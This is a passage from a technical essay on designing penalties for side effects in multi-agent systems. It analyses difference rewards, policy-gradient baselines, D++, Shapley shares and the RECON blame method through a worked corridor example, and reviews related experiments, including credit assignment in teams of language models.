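Doing nothing can also be a poor reference. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari simulated people who each chose three out of four music formats and were happier when their friends made the same choices. One difference reward compared each person's choice with having no format, and another compared it with having all four. The first, which closely resembles a standard mechanism from economics, did far worse. Having three formats is much closer to having all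 four than to having none, so the pattern from the corridor probably explains this result too.

The aristocrat utility did best in Tumer and Wolpert's study of imperfect measuring devices. Each device had a fixed error, and each agent decided whether to include its device in a group. The aim was for the group's errors to cancel out, so the system-wide quantity was something to minimise, like harm. With 100 devices, agents that used the aristocrat utility came closest to zero error in 200 steps. A simple search that kept any improvement did less well, and agents that received the system-wide score had difficulty learning. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility and simple search differed by a factor of twenty. A larger collection offers more ways to cancel errors, but only agents with the aristocrat utility made much use of them. Agents with an ordinary difference signal improved at about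 the same rate as random choice.

### Baselines in policy-gradient learning

Researchers who train neural networks with policy-gradient learning use the same subtraction, and they call any quantity subtracted from the signal a baseline. In this method, an agent keeps a probability for each action and adjusts it after every trial. The adjustment is the signal, minus any baseline, multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. For a robot that chooses between two routes with equal probability, this gradient is one half after entering and minus one half after the detour.

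A baseline that ignores the agent's action doesn't change the average adjustment. Subtracting 10 from the robot's signal lowers the adjustment by 5 after it enters and raises it by 5 after it takes the detour, and since both are equally likely, the changes cancel. In general, if π(a) is the probability of action a and ∇ stands for the gradient,

average of r(b) × ∇log π(a) = r(b) × ∇(sum of π(a) over all actions) = r(b) × ∇1 = 0.

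This solves a problem with the aristocrat utility. If its weights are the agent's own action probabilities, they change as the agent learns, which changes the penalty and therefore what the agent learns. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, explain that this circularity had led earlier researchers to prefer fixed reference actions. Their method, COMA, uses the aristocrat form as a baseline, so the changing weights don't affect the average adjustment. The designer also doesn't have to choose a reference action, which *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) likewise describes as a problem. COMA doesn't need a simulator either, because a neural network called a critic estimates the outcome of each action. In simulated battles from the game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than similar methods without the baseline.

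*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives upper limits on how much more an agent's adjustments vary than they would if the designer could average out the other agents' actions. The limit grows in proportion to the number of other agents when there is no baseline, but doesn't depend on that number when COMA's baseline is used. Unlike Bagnell and Ng's result, these are upper limits, so some systems will have much less noise. They also assume that the critic's values are exact.

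Kuba and colleagues found that the best baseline for this kind of learning gives rare actions more weight than the aristocrat form does. An agent makes a larger adjustment after a rare action than after a common one, so noise in the signal for rare actions does more damage. With two actions, their formula swaps the probabilities. For a robot that enters 90% of the time, the aristocrat utility puts a weight of 0.9 on the harm from entering and 0.1 on the harm from the detour, while the best baseline puts 0.1 on entering and 0.9 on the detour. In their own example, which has three actions, one much more common than the others, the best baseline reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673. It also stabilised training in their experiments, though unevenly. It cut the variability in the size of the adjustments by about two-thirds in one StarCraft battle, but by less than a tenth in a simulated running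 task with six agents.

Their result also shows how a baseline can add noise. The extra variance is proportional to the square of the distance between the baseline and the best one. Using the unmodified shared reward is the same as using a baseline of zero, so a reference term reduces noise only if it is typically closer to the best baseline than zero is. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes this comparison for teams of language models and gives a sufficient condition for a counterfactual baseline to improve on the shared reward.

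### Noise that no reference term removes

In the corridor, even the best reference term leaves some noise, because an exactly factored penalty has to reflect the robot's marginal harm, which depends on the other robots. When every robot tosses a coin and learns by policy gradient, the variance of our robot's adjustments is 73.75 with the team penalty, 25.75 with the detour as the reference and 6.75 with the aristocrat utility. The remaining 6.75 comes entirely from variation in marginal harm. Kuba and colleagues show that, in general, a baseline can reduce the variance that comes from the agent's own random choices, but not the variance that the surroundings and the other agents cause in its average adjustment.

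The designer can reduce this remaining noise only by changing what the agents do or what they know. A robot that could see into the corridor before choosing would learn a separate penalty for each situation, and much of the noise would become useful information. Another method, CLEAN, deals with the noise that agents create by experimenting. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes CLEAN as a method in which each agent always takes the action it currently believes is best. The agent explores only by calculation, using a formula for the team's score to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, so its teammates never see its experiments. In the corridor, marginal harm would stay constant as long as the other robots kept to their routes.

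Random events are another source of noise, and subtraction can remove this noise or add to it. In Moghaddasi's simulation, eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random. To find an agent's difference reward, the simulator repeats a single step without that agent's firefighting, using the same random numbers. A gust that would have spread the fire in either case then cancels out. If the second run used new random numbers, the difference would include the randomness of two separate runs and have about twice the variance of one. A simulator used to compute a penalty should therefore be able to repeat the same random events.

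Moghaddasi's results are good evidence for the difference signal, because the learning method was the same and only the reward changed. The score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, averaged 26.6% with the shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. In all eight pairs of runs, difference rewards did better than the shared reward. They also did better in all eight pairs than a local reward that counted the cells an agent treated in or beside the fire, whether or not a teammate was treating the same ones. So the choice of signal can matter even in a team of eight. However, Moghaddasi's simulator computed these differences exactly, and a critic's estimates of the same kind of credit did no better than the shared reward.

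### When one agent makes no difference

Even without noise, a difference penalty can teach an agent nothing. If two fire crews wet the same cell, Moghaddasi's simulator gives neither of them any credit, because the cell would still have been wet if either crew had been absent. The opposite case is a job that no agent can do alone, such as Zerbel and Tumer's example in *The Power of Suggestion* of a table that takes three robots to lift. The first robot to try is doing the right thing, but its difference reward is zero because the table doesn't move. The robots learn nothing unless all three happen to try at the same moment.

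D++, which Rahmattalabi and colleagues introduced in 2016, rewards such a robot for what it could achieve with help. The designer imagines n extra copies of the agent doing the same thing, and computes

D++ = (score with n extra copies − actual score) ÷ n.

With two imaginary helpers the table moves, and the robot receives half the value of moving it. Dividing by n means that a job that needs one more robot earns more than a job that needs five more. The usual procedure first computes the ordinary difference reward and uses it unless D++ with a full set of helpers gives a higher value. In that case, it adds helpers one at a time until the reward rises.

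Imagining copies of an agent helps little when a task needs different kinds of robot. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019) simulated exploring rovers whose targets each required a particular mix of rover types. Rovers that imagined only copies of themselves failed to coordinate. When each rover learned which types of helper tended to produce a reward, the rovers performed over 40% better than when the types were chosen at random.

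For side effects, D++ suits harm that several agents could prevent together. Suppose a fallen shelf blocks the corridor and only two robots together can lift it. A robot that tries alone doesn't reduce total harm, so its difference penalty is the same as if it had ignored the shelf. D++ adds an imaginary copy of the robot, and since the two could lift the shelf, the robot gets credit for trying.

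D++ can fail the first test when it is used as a penalty for causing harm. A robot that enters an empty corridor causes no harm. With one imaginary copy, harm would be 24, so D++ sets the robot's penalty at 24. With two copies, harm would be 32 and the penalty would be half that, 16. Both penalties exceed the detour's cost of 15. If all three robots start on the detour, none will enter the corridor, and the total cost stays at 45 instead of falling to 30. The penalty rises when a robot enters although total harm does not, so it isn't factored. A designer who uses D++ for side effects should therefore restrict it to actions that prevent harm, or use it only early in training.

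D++ also doesn't help when there are already more than enough agents to cause the harm. Suppose two robots were enough to block the corridor completely, so that total harm was 32 with either two or three. If all three go in, removing one or adding copies doesn't change the harm, so each robot's difference penalty and D++ penalty are both zero, even though the three together cause 32 units of harm. Zerbel and Tumer note the same limitation for rewards, where D++ gives no guidance once enough agents have coordinated.

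## Charging shares that add up to the total harm

A reviewer may want the agents' penalties to add up to exactly the harm they did together, but difference penalties don't do this. When two robots block the corridor, their penalties of 24 each sum to 48, twice the harm. When three robots block it, their penalties of 8 each sum to 24, although the total harm is 32. Penalties from the aristocrat utility don't add up to the harm either, since they sum to 20 with two robots and 12 with three.

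*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) splits costs and revenues into one term for each group of agents. Splitting total harm the same way shows where the mismatch comes from. Each pair of robots in the corridor contributes 24. The group of three contributes −40, because three pairs would make 72 and the harm is only 32. A difference penalty charges every member of a group that group's full term. With two robots, the one pair term counts twice. With three, each pair term counts twice and the −40 counts three times, which gives 144 − 120 = 24. If an agent taking its reference action is charged nothing, exactly factored penalties add up to the total harm for every joint plan only when the harm has no terms for groups of two or more, as with scraped door frames.

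### A limit on every exactly factored penalty

Other reference terms can sometimes make the sum come out right. An exactly factored penalty for agent i always has the form H − rᵢ, where rᵢ ignores agent i's own action. For n agents, the penalties therefore sum to nH minus all the reference terms. If that sum equals H for every joint plan, then

(n − 1)H = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

Each term on the right leaves out one agent, so total harm can't contain an interaction among all n agents. Conversely, if H is a sum of terms that each leave out one agent, the designer can multiply those terms by n − 1 and use them as the reference terms.

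There is a simple check. Choose two actions for each agent, list all the joint plans these allow, and add up their harms with a sign that flips whenever one agent switches. The term r₁ is the same before and after agent 1 switches, so it cancels, and the other terms cancel in the same way. The result has to be zero. For the corridor it is

H(3) − 3H(2) + 3H(1) − H(0) = 32 − 72 + 0 − 0 = −40,

where the number in brackets is how many robots are in the corridor. So no exactly factored penalties add up in the corridor, whatever the designer subtracts. With only two agents the condition is stricter still, because any interaction between them involves everyone.

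If the third robot had raised the harm to 72 instead of 32, the check would give zero. The designer could then subtract 48 from a robot's penalty whenever both of the others were in the corridor. With three robots there, each would get a penalty of 24, for a total of 72. With two there, each would get a penalty of 24 and the robot on the detour would get a reward of 24, for the required total of 24. The penalties would add up to the total harm only because the designer rewards one robot for staying out while the other two do damage.

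Adding a fourth robot in another building would also solve the problem. It can't affect the corridor, so no interaction involves all four robots. The first three can keep their difference penalties, and the fourth robot's penalty makes up the difference between their sum and the total harm, which is −24 when two robots block the corridor and 8 when three do. The fourth robot's penalty is still exactly factored, since nothing it does changes its penalty or the total harm.

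### Why firms have someone outside the team

Economists have a similar result about pay. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) argued that free riding gives the principal, who sets the team's pay, a new role in running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget. He suggested that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate therefore have an advantage over partnerships that share out everything they produce.

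*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof. The n members of a team divide all of its output, and they can observe only the total, not each other's effort. Suppose one member slacks a little and output falls by 1. At the efficient level of effort, the effort saved is also worth about 1 to that member, so the member's pay must fall by about 1 to deter slacking. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall by that much. Total pay must then fall by about n, but there is only 1 less to divide. Border shows that no rule for dividing the output avoids this problem, even if pay jumps at some threshold.

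The remedy is to let some money leave the team. Each member gets a bonus worth more than the cost of their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Efficient effort is then stable. For software agents, the designer can take the principal's place.

Teams whose members dislike risk are an exception. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when the outcome is low. Among contracts that balance the budget, it can produce efficient effort under the widest range of conditions. But an agent trained to maximise its average reward is indifferent to risk, so this exception is of little use to a designer.

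A warehouse operator can see which robots entered the corridor, which makes this case easier than Holmstrom's setting in that respect, but the limit on exactly factored penalties applies here too. Penalties can still add up to the total harm H if they change in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The simplest scheme gives each of n agents a penalty of H/n, which is factored because it always rises and falls with H. In the corridor, a robot that joins another one raises its own penalty by 8 and saves 15, so it enters. The robot on the detour is also penalized 8 for a blockage it had no part in.

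### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is the usual way to divide a total without charging bystanders. It treats the robots now in the corridor as if they had arrived one at a time, and charges each for the harm it added on arrival, averaged over every possible order. With two robots, the first adds nothing and the second adds 24, so each is charged 12. With three, the arrivals add 0, 24 and 8 in turn. Each robot is equally likely to have come first, second or third, so each is charged 32 ÷ 3, or about 10.67.

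| Other robots in the corridor | Marginal harm of entering | Shapley share for entering | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 24 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 10.67 | 15 |

These shares do well on both of Wolpert and Tumer's tests. They are factored here because a robot on the detour gets no penalty, and entering raises a robot's penalty in exactly the cases where it raises total harm. They are also easy to learn from, with a learnability of about 2.43 when every robot chooses by coin toss, compared with 1.91 for the difference penalty with the detour as its reference.

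The robots still don't settle on the best outcome, which has one robot in the corridor and a total cost of 30. From there, a second robot enters because its cost is 12 if it enters and 15 if it stays out, and the total rises to 39. The third then enters because its cost falls from 15 to 10.67, and the total settles at 32. Having all three robots in the corridor is now the only stable outcome, and it is the same one they would reach with no penalty. With the difference penalty, the outcome with a total cost of 30 is also stable.

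Any rule that divides the harm equally among the robots in the corridor and charges nothing for the detour gives 12 and 10.67, so switching to another such rule won't help. Scaling the difference penalties until they sum to H, much as Rustagi and Saisubramanian normalise their blame scores, gives the same figures. Multiplying the Shapley shares by 1.5 would keep the second and third robots out of the corridor, but the shares would then sum to 1.5 times the harm.

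Shapley shares can also fail the test of direction. In the variant where two robots are enough to block the corridor, the third would do no further harm by entering, but its share would be 10.67. If a detour lowered its reward by only 5, it would take the detour even though this would benefit no one.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this kind of failure isn't peculiar to the Shapley value. They measure harm as the shortfall from the best result the team could have achieved, and ask four things of a rule for sharing blame:

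- The shares add up to the shortfall.
- Agents in equivalent positions get equal shares.
- An agent that could have made no difference gets none.
- An agent never gets more blame for a choice that leaves the team at least as well off.

The last condition is about half of the test for a factored penalty, and no rule meets all four conditions in every case. The proof uses two agents who each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Any other combination earns 0.9. When both choose 0, the shortfall is 2, and each agent gets a blame of 1 because either could have fixed it alone. If the first agent switches to 1, the shortfall drops to 1.1, but the second agent can no longer affect the result. The first agent then has to take all 1.1, so improving the team's result has raised its blame.

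Triantafyllou and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated grid world, where one agent steered and another could override it for a penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first, so its blame should have been lowest when that model was accurate. This held when blame was measured by marginal contribution, the amount by which the agent could have reduced the shortfall on its own, but not when it was measured by the Shapley value.

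### What Shapley shares do guarantee

Shapley shares guarantee at least one stable outcome, where no agent can lower its own cost by switching alone. As with exactly factored penalties, each switch changes a shared function by as much as it changes the agent's own cost, but here that function isn't total cost. For the corridor, the harm part of the function is the running sum of the shares charged to the robots as they enter one by one. It is 0 after the first robot, 12 after the second and 22.67 after the third.

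| Robots in the corridor | Total cost | Function the robots minimise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 39 | 27 |
| 3 | 32 | 22.67 |

Each robot that enters lowers the function, even when it raises the total cost. The bar problem probably shows the same thing on a larger scale. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that equal shares are Shapley shares when the total depends only on how many agents take part. The equal division of each night's reward was therefore a Shapley division, and it made attendance worse as the agents learned.

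Their main theorem concerns agents that choose among shared resources such as roads or network links, where the harm at each resource depends on who uses it and only its users are charged for it. A designer who wants shares that add up to the total harm, and a stable outcome for every possible set of resources and options, must use the Shapley value or one of its weighted versions. They cite a case in which, for any positive weights the designer gives the agents, some arrangement makes even the best stable outcome worth only half of what the agents could have achieved. Marginal contributions, which they credit to Wolpert and Tumer, avoid this loss but don't generally add up to the total harm.

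One weighted version works surprisingly well in the corridor. The designer lists the robots in a fixed order, A, B and C, and charges each only for the harm it adds to that of the robots before it. These charges always sum to H. Robot A is charged nothing, so it enters. B and C would each be charged 24 for joining it, so they take the detour, and the total is 30. With these charges, the robots also leave the bad outcome in which all three are in the corridor. B, which is charged 24 there, leaves first. C's charge then rises from 8 to 24, so it leaves too.

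This works because the robots are identical, so it doesn't matter which one gets the corridor. If A's detour counted as 1 instead of 15, the best plan would be to send A round and let B through, for a total of 16. A would still enter, because it is not penalized for any harm it causes, and the total would stay at 30. A fixed order can be a good choice when the designer knows which robot should have priority, but the designer has to get the order right.

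### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers who train language models have adopted the Shapley value to decide which part of a system earned a reward, but in experiments so far, they haven't trained on shares that add up to the total reward.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a system in which a planner splits up a question and hands the parts to workers that use search tools. The same language model plays every role. Although SHARP's name refers to Shapley, each worker's credit is a difference reward, the team's result minus the result with that worker's contribution masked out. SHARP adds this credit to the team reward and to a smaller reward for valid tool use. It averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best system without individual credit. On MuSiQue, one of the four, the score was 47.00 with no individual credit, 47.60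 when only the planner received it, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 when both did.

These results show that the credit helped, which is indirect evidence that it rewards the right actions. The share of worker calls that made the result worse also fell, from 5.48% to 4.40%, but SHARP identifies harmful calls with the same credit signal it trains on. Leaving aside the reward for tool use, the workers' signal should be factored if masking accurately shows how the team would do without them. The planner's credit is more doubtful, because it is the average of the workers' positive credits. A planner that relies on one indispensable worker gets full credit, but one that sends two workers who both find the answer gets none, because neither worker is indispensable, even though the team did just as well. The team reward offsets some of this, but a designer who wants backup workers should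 check the planner's signal separately.

In *CASI*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute true Shapley values. Their system has one language model write five search queries for each request, and an auction then picks advertisements from the combined results. The queries take the place of agents. A frozen model estimates the value of all 31 non-empty subsets of the five queries, and each query's credit is its Shapley share. Cheng and colleagues then subtract the average credit, so that the credits sum to zero rather than to the total value, scale them, and add them to the reward for the whole set.

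In tests on 1,000 new requests, training with Shapley credit raised the model's value from 60.32 to 66.70. Training with the shared reward alone lowered it to 43.30, and training with each query's value by itself lowered it to 55.00. In a week-long live test, the Shapley-trained model produced 3.51% more advertiser value than the existing system. None of these comparisons includes a model trained on difference rewards, so they don't show that Shapley credit is better.

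In the most direct check of direction in this work, Cheng and colleagues also replayed the auction for every subset of queries on 1,200 requests and compared the results with the frozen model's estimates. When adding a query changed the replayed value, the estimate moved in the same direction only 59% of the time. Agreement on the queries' relative credit was 64% when each query was judged by itself and 54% when it was judged as an addition to the other four. A difference reward depends entirely on how well the model estimates the effect of adding a query to the other four. Averaging over smaller subsets may therefore have helped because the estimates were better there, which would be a reason to use Shapley credit unrelated to whether the shares add up to the total.

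In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme in which the agents' Shapley credits add up to the system's score after a successful run, and a judge divides each agent's credit among its messages. After a failure, the scheme locates the first error and favours responses that repair it. The proposal is theoretical and has no experiments. Under the Shapley value, an agent can gain credit by duplicating another's work. Yang and colleagues argue that it would earn almost nothing, but that is true only of the difference reward. If either of two agents could produce a correct answer worth 1, each gets a Shapley credit of 0.5. An idle agent that starts copying takes 0.5 from the other agent's credit without changing the team's score.

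### When to insist on the sum

In training, there is little reason to make the penalties add up to the total harm. They are numbers in a program, and nobody loses anything if they sum to 48 when the harm is 24. It does matter if a robot compares a share of 12 with 15 when its marginal harm is 24, because using 24 would reverse the comparison. Difference penalties also take less computation, since each needs only one extra evaluation of total harm. An exact Shapley calculation can need one for every subset of the agents, which is more than a million for twenty agents.

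An incident report, unlike a penalty, is meant to account for all the harm that occurred. If three robots enter a corridor that two would have blocked, a report based on difference penalties would attribute none of the 32 units of harm to any robot. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same gap in a test with four agents. When no agent could have improved the result alone, marginal contributions assigned no blame, whereas the Shapley value always accounted for the full shortfall. Shapley shares are a reasonable choice for incident reports, provided that nobody also uses them as a penalty. If the robots' owners expect to pay according to the report, they will plan for those charges, and the second robot will again enter the corridor.

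Compensation is the hardest case, because real money has to reach the people who were harmed. To keep the incentives right, an operator can charge each owner for their robot's marginal harm and pay the workers for the actual harm. The operator keeps a surplus of 24 when two robots block the corridor and covers a shortfall of 8 when three do. This gives it a reason to want exactly two robots in the corridor, so it shouldn't also direct traffic.

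The operator could instead make the charges match the harm on average. If every robot tosses a coin, the difference penalties sum to 21 a day on average, and total harm averages 13. A fixed refund of 2.67 a day to each owner would return the surplus of 8. The refund doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the penalties stay exactly factored. But once the robots settle on sending only one through the corridor, the operator collects no penalties and loses 8 a day until it resets the refund. If it bases each owner's new refund on their own robot's past penalties, the owners gain a reason to increase those penalties.

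## How side-effect penalties tried so far fare on the two tests

Most of the signals in the previous sections come from research on improving team performance. Researchers who study side effects have developed their own penalties, usually without asking whether they are factored or learnable, but both tests apply to them. The penalty closest to the corridor problem is RECON (Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors). Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) describe it in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, the preprint of their warehouse paper.

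### How RECON divides the blame

Each robot first plans its own task as if the others weren't there. A central monitor estimates the combined harm of these plans. If it exceeds a tolerance set by the designer, a blame resolver divides the harm among the robots, and each robot plans again with its share as a penalty.

The blame resolver divides the harm by working out how much lower it would have been if one robot had been different. Rustagi and Saisubramanian distinguish an agent's own features, such as its position, from shared features that agents can change, such as the sizes of the shelves they are moving. In their model, harm depends only on the changeable shared features, and the resolver varies only those. A joint state's "counterfactual neighbours" are the states that differ from it only in these features, and a robot's own neighbours differ only in the ones it controls. A robot with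 a large shelf is therefore compared with the same robot in the same place with a small shelf. Rustagi and Saisubramanian argue that moving the robot elsewhere in the comparison would reveal nothing about the harm from several large shelves. Their method is a sensible way to find the cause, but it may not match the robot's choices. A robot with orders to deliver a large shelf can't swap it for a small one, and may only be able to reduce harm by taking another route.

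Let H be the harm in the current joint state, mᵢ the lowest harm among robot i's neighbours, and H* the greatest harm possible. The robot's raw blame is

bᵢ = ½ (H* + ε + H − mᵢ),

where ε is a small constant that the figures below leave out. Its penalty is its share of all the raw blame, multiplied by the harm:

Bᵢ = H × bᵢ ÷ (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ).

In the corridor example, the changeable feature can be the choice of route. H* is 32, and a robot's current route counts among its neighbours. Suppose two robots are in the corridor, so that H is 24. Either could reduce the harm to zero by leaving, so each has a raw blame of ½ (32 + 24) = 28. The robot on the detour can't reduce the harm, so its raw blame is ½ (32 + 0) = 16. The three raw blames total 72, so each robot in the corridor gets a penalty of 24 × 28 ÷ 72, or 9.33, and the robot on the detour gets 5.33. With all three in the corridor,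 each gets 10.67.

| Other robots in the corridor | Penalty for entering | Penalty for the detour | Difference | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.33 | 0 | 9.33 | 24 |
| 2 | 10.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 8 |

The penalty passes the first test here, because the difference is positive exactly when entering does harm. It isn't exactly factored, but no penalty that always adds up to the total harm could be exactly factored in this corridor. The incentive to stay out is less than half of the marginal harm when one other robot is in the corridor, and two-thirds of the marginal harm when two others are. If each robot added this penalty to its task cost, all three would enter to save 15, and the total cost would be 32, the same as without a penalty.

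When every robot tosses a coin, entering raises the penalty by 6 on average and the noise variance is 11.8, which gives a learnability of about 1.75. This is better than the team penalty's 1.25 but slightly worse than the 1.91 for a difference penalty that uses the detour as its reference.

The robot on the detour gets a penalty of 5.33 because of the H* in the formula. Raw blame always lies between half of H* and all of it, so the penalty for a robot that caused all the harm can't be more than twice a bystander's. This matters more as the number of robots grows. Suppose 22 more robots work in another part of the building and can't affect the corridor. When two robots block it, each of those two now gets a penalty of only 1.58, and the penalties for the 23 bystanders add up to 87% of the harm.

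RECON also fails the first test in some systems. In the variant where two robots already do 32 units of harm, a third robot that joins them raises its own penalty from 6.40 to 10.67 even though it adds no harm. RECON can also raise an agent's blame for improving the result, an error that sharing rules can make in Triantafyllou and colleagues' two-agent example. When the first agent's switch lowers the shortfall from 2 to 1.1, RECON correctly lowers that agent's blame from 1 to 0.67, because the second agent still receives some blame although it is now powerless. But if the switch lowered the shortfall only to 1.9, the first agent's blame would rise to 1.26 even though the team was better off.

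Newer schemes for dividing blame raise the same questions. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) scales each agent's penalty by a score for its responsibility, so the penalty is factored only if the score tracks marginal harm. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), on tool-using agents, withholds a fraction of the penalty for each consequence to account for uncertainty about the cause, then divides the rest equally among the steps responsible. If nothing were withheld, this rule would give each robot in the corridor a penalty of 12 or 10.67, the equal shares at which the second and third robots enter.

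### Replanning with a fixed charge

RECON's robots give the task strict priority and reduce harm only as far as the task allows, rather than adding the penalty to their task cost. The designer can relax this priority by setting a slack, the amount of task performance a robot may give up. Rustagi and Saisubramanian justify the priority by assuming that the side effects are undesirable but not catastrophic. With no slack, the corridor robots won't take a detour that adds 15 to their task cost, whatever the penalty, and the harm stays at 32. With a slack of 15 or more, any positive difference in penalty is enough to make them take the detour, so it no longer matters that RECON's differences are too small.

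*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order. Its agent must first satisfy a limit on harm to others, then pursue its own objective within that limit. This is safer when the harm is serious, but neither order corrects a penalty that pushes the agent toward the wrong actions.

The robots also don't receive the table of penalties above. RECON starts each robot's penalties at zero, computes blame for the initial plans, and attaches the result to the robot's own state. All three corridor robots start in the corridor, so each one's penalties become 10.67 for the corridor and 0 for the detour. This own-action penalty contains no noise from the other robots, and each robot can replan without information about them, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

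But the figure of 10.67 applies only while all three robots are in the corridor. If the slack is at least 15, every robot that replans takes the detour, so the result depends on how many robots the designer allows to replan.

| Robots that replan | Robots left in the corridor | Total harm H | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

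Replanning two of the three gives the best outcome, but the designer can't tell from the penalty to stop at two. Measuring only the harm wouldn't help either, since it is zero in both of the last two rows. Running RECON again after all three have left would find no harm and set no penalties, so all three would go back in.

Attaching blame to a robot's own state also causes difficulty when the robot is in the same state under several joint plans. The blame for a robot in the corridor might be 0, 9.33 or 10.67, depending on the joint state, but the robot's list has only one entry for the corridor. The published algorithm writes the blame for each joint state into that entry without specifying how to combine the values. A designer could average them, weighted by how often each case occurs, but the robot would still get the same penalty in situations that call for different ones.

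### RECON's results and the fairness of the comparison

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings and averaged their results over five versions of each. In one, underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral. In another, robots cooked soup and had to keep the ingredients away from the rubbish bins. In the third, robots moved large shelves through narrow warehouse corridors.

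With 25 robots, Rustagi and Saisubramanian varied the share that replanned from 10% to 100%, starting with the robots that had the most blame. RECON reduced harm considerably without changing most of the robots' plans. In systems of up to 100 robots, with half of them replanning, RECON consistently left less harm than the alternatives. Computation time was reasonable for 100 warehouse robots, at 12.4 minutes compared with 10.0 for a difference reward, but the kitchen took 205 minutes. Some harm remained even when every robot replanned, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute to the task taking priority.

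They also ran the underwater task on two small wheeled robots called TurtleBots. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of the alternatives, the considerate reward, in which one agent takes account of its effects on others.

| Method | States in which harm occurred | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40.33% | 5.42 |
| Difference reward | 38.86% | 6.73 |
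| Considerate reward | 46.83% | 4.77 |
| RECON, extended version | 10.33% | 5.33 |

RECON's advantage is far larger than the variation between runs, but the difference reward had no detectable effect. This is surprising because the difference reward is exactly factored in theory and beat both a shared and a local reward in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation. The reason may be how Rustagi and Saisubramanian set up the baseline. To save computation, their difference reward examines only some of an agent's counterfactual neighbours and uses the one with the most harm as its reference.

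That choice is harmless by itself. The greatest harm the robot could cause, given what the others do, doesn't depend on what the robot does, so the penalty stays exactly factored. A robot in the corridor would get 0, and a robot on the detour would get a credit of 0, 24 or 8. Storing these figures the way RECON stores blame would cause a problem. All three robots start in the corridor, where their penalty is 32 − 32 = 0. The detour, which nobody has tried, also keeps its starting value of 0. The credit of 8 for leaving never enters the list, so the robots have no reason to change. Stored this way, the baseline's penalties would lead to almost exactly the same behavior as no penalty, as they did on the TurtleBots.

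If the reference were the least harmful action instead, the same list would contain 8 for the corridor and 0 for the detour, so the penalty would favour leaving. This difference penalty is the term H − mᵢ in RECON's formula. A fair test would compare it with RECON's full blame score, using the same neighbours and way of storing penalties for both.

RECON had a second advantage in the TurtleBot comparison. Its extended version uses supervised learning to estimate penalties for situations the robots haven't met, and trains on counterfactual examples as well as real ones. The difference reward had no such extension. The extension can't explain all of RECON's lead, since the basic version also did better in simulation, but it makes the gap of 28.5 percentage points a poor measure of the value of RECON's blame formula.

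The kind of harm in these experiments also suits RECON. The simulations count the number N of robots with a harmful feature, such as a large shelf in a corridor, and add a penalty proportional to log(αN + 1), where α sets how sensitive harm is to that number. With α at 1 and natural logarithms, the first robot contributes 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, so the first robot does the most harm, whereas in the corridor example it does none. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's project page also describes a robot test that counts harm when either or both robots carry boxes over marked places. In such settings, a robot that gives up the harmful feature reduces harm whatever the other robots do, so even a fixed penalty for having the feature pushes it toward less harm. These experiments are good evidence that RECON can reduce such harm at scale, but weaker evidence about harm that arises only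 when several robots act together, where an outdated penalty does the most damage.

### Consideration for whoever comes next

Alamdari and colleagues designed their considerate reward for a simpler situation. A single agent learns, and the others have fixed ways of behaving and act only after it has finished. One of their examples is a robot in a kitchen that students share. The robot receives its ordinary reward at every step, multiplied by a weight α₁. At the end, it also receives

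α₂ × (expected future return of the others, given how the robot leaves the kitchen),

with a discount for time if the designer uses one. The robot doesn't need to know who will come next, only a set of possible value functions (estimates of how well someone could do from a given state) and their probabilities.

Suppose total harm is the return the others lose. The penalty then changes by exactly as much as total harm if the value functions are accurate, there is no discount and both weights are 1. No other agents are learning, so they add no noise to the penalty. The considerate reward can pass both tests easily because the setting removes most of the conflict between them.

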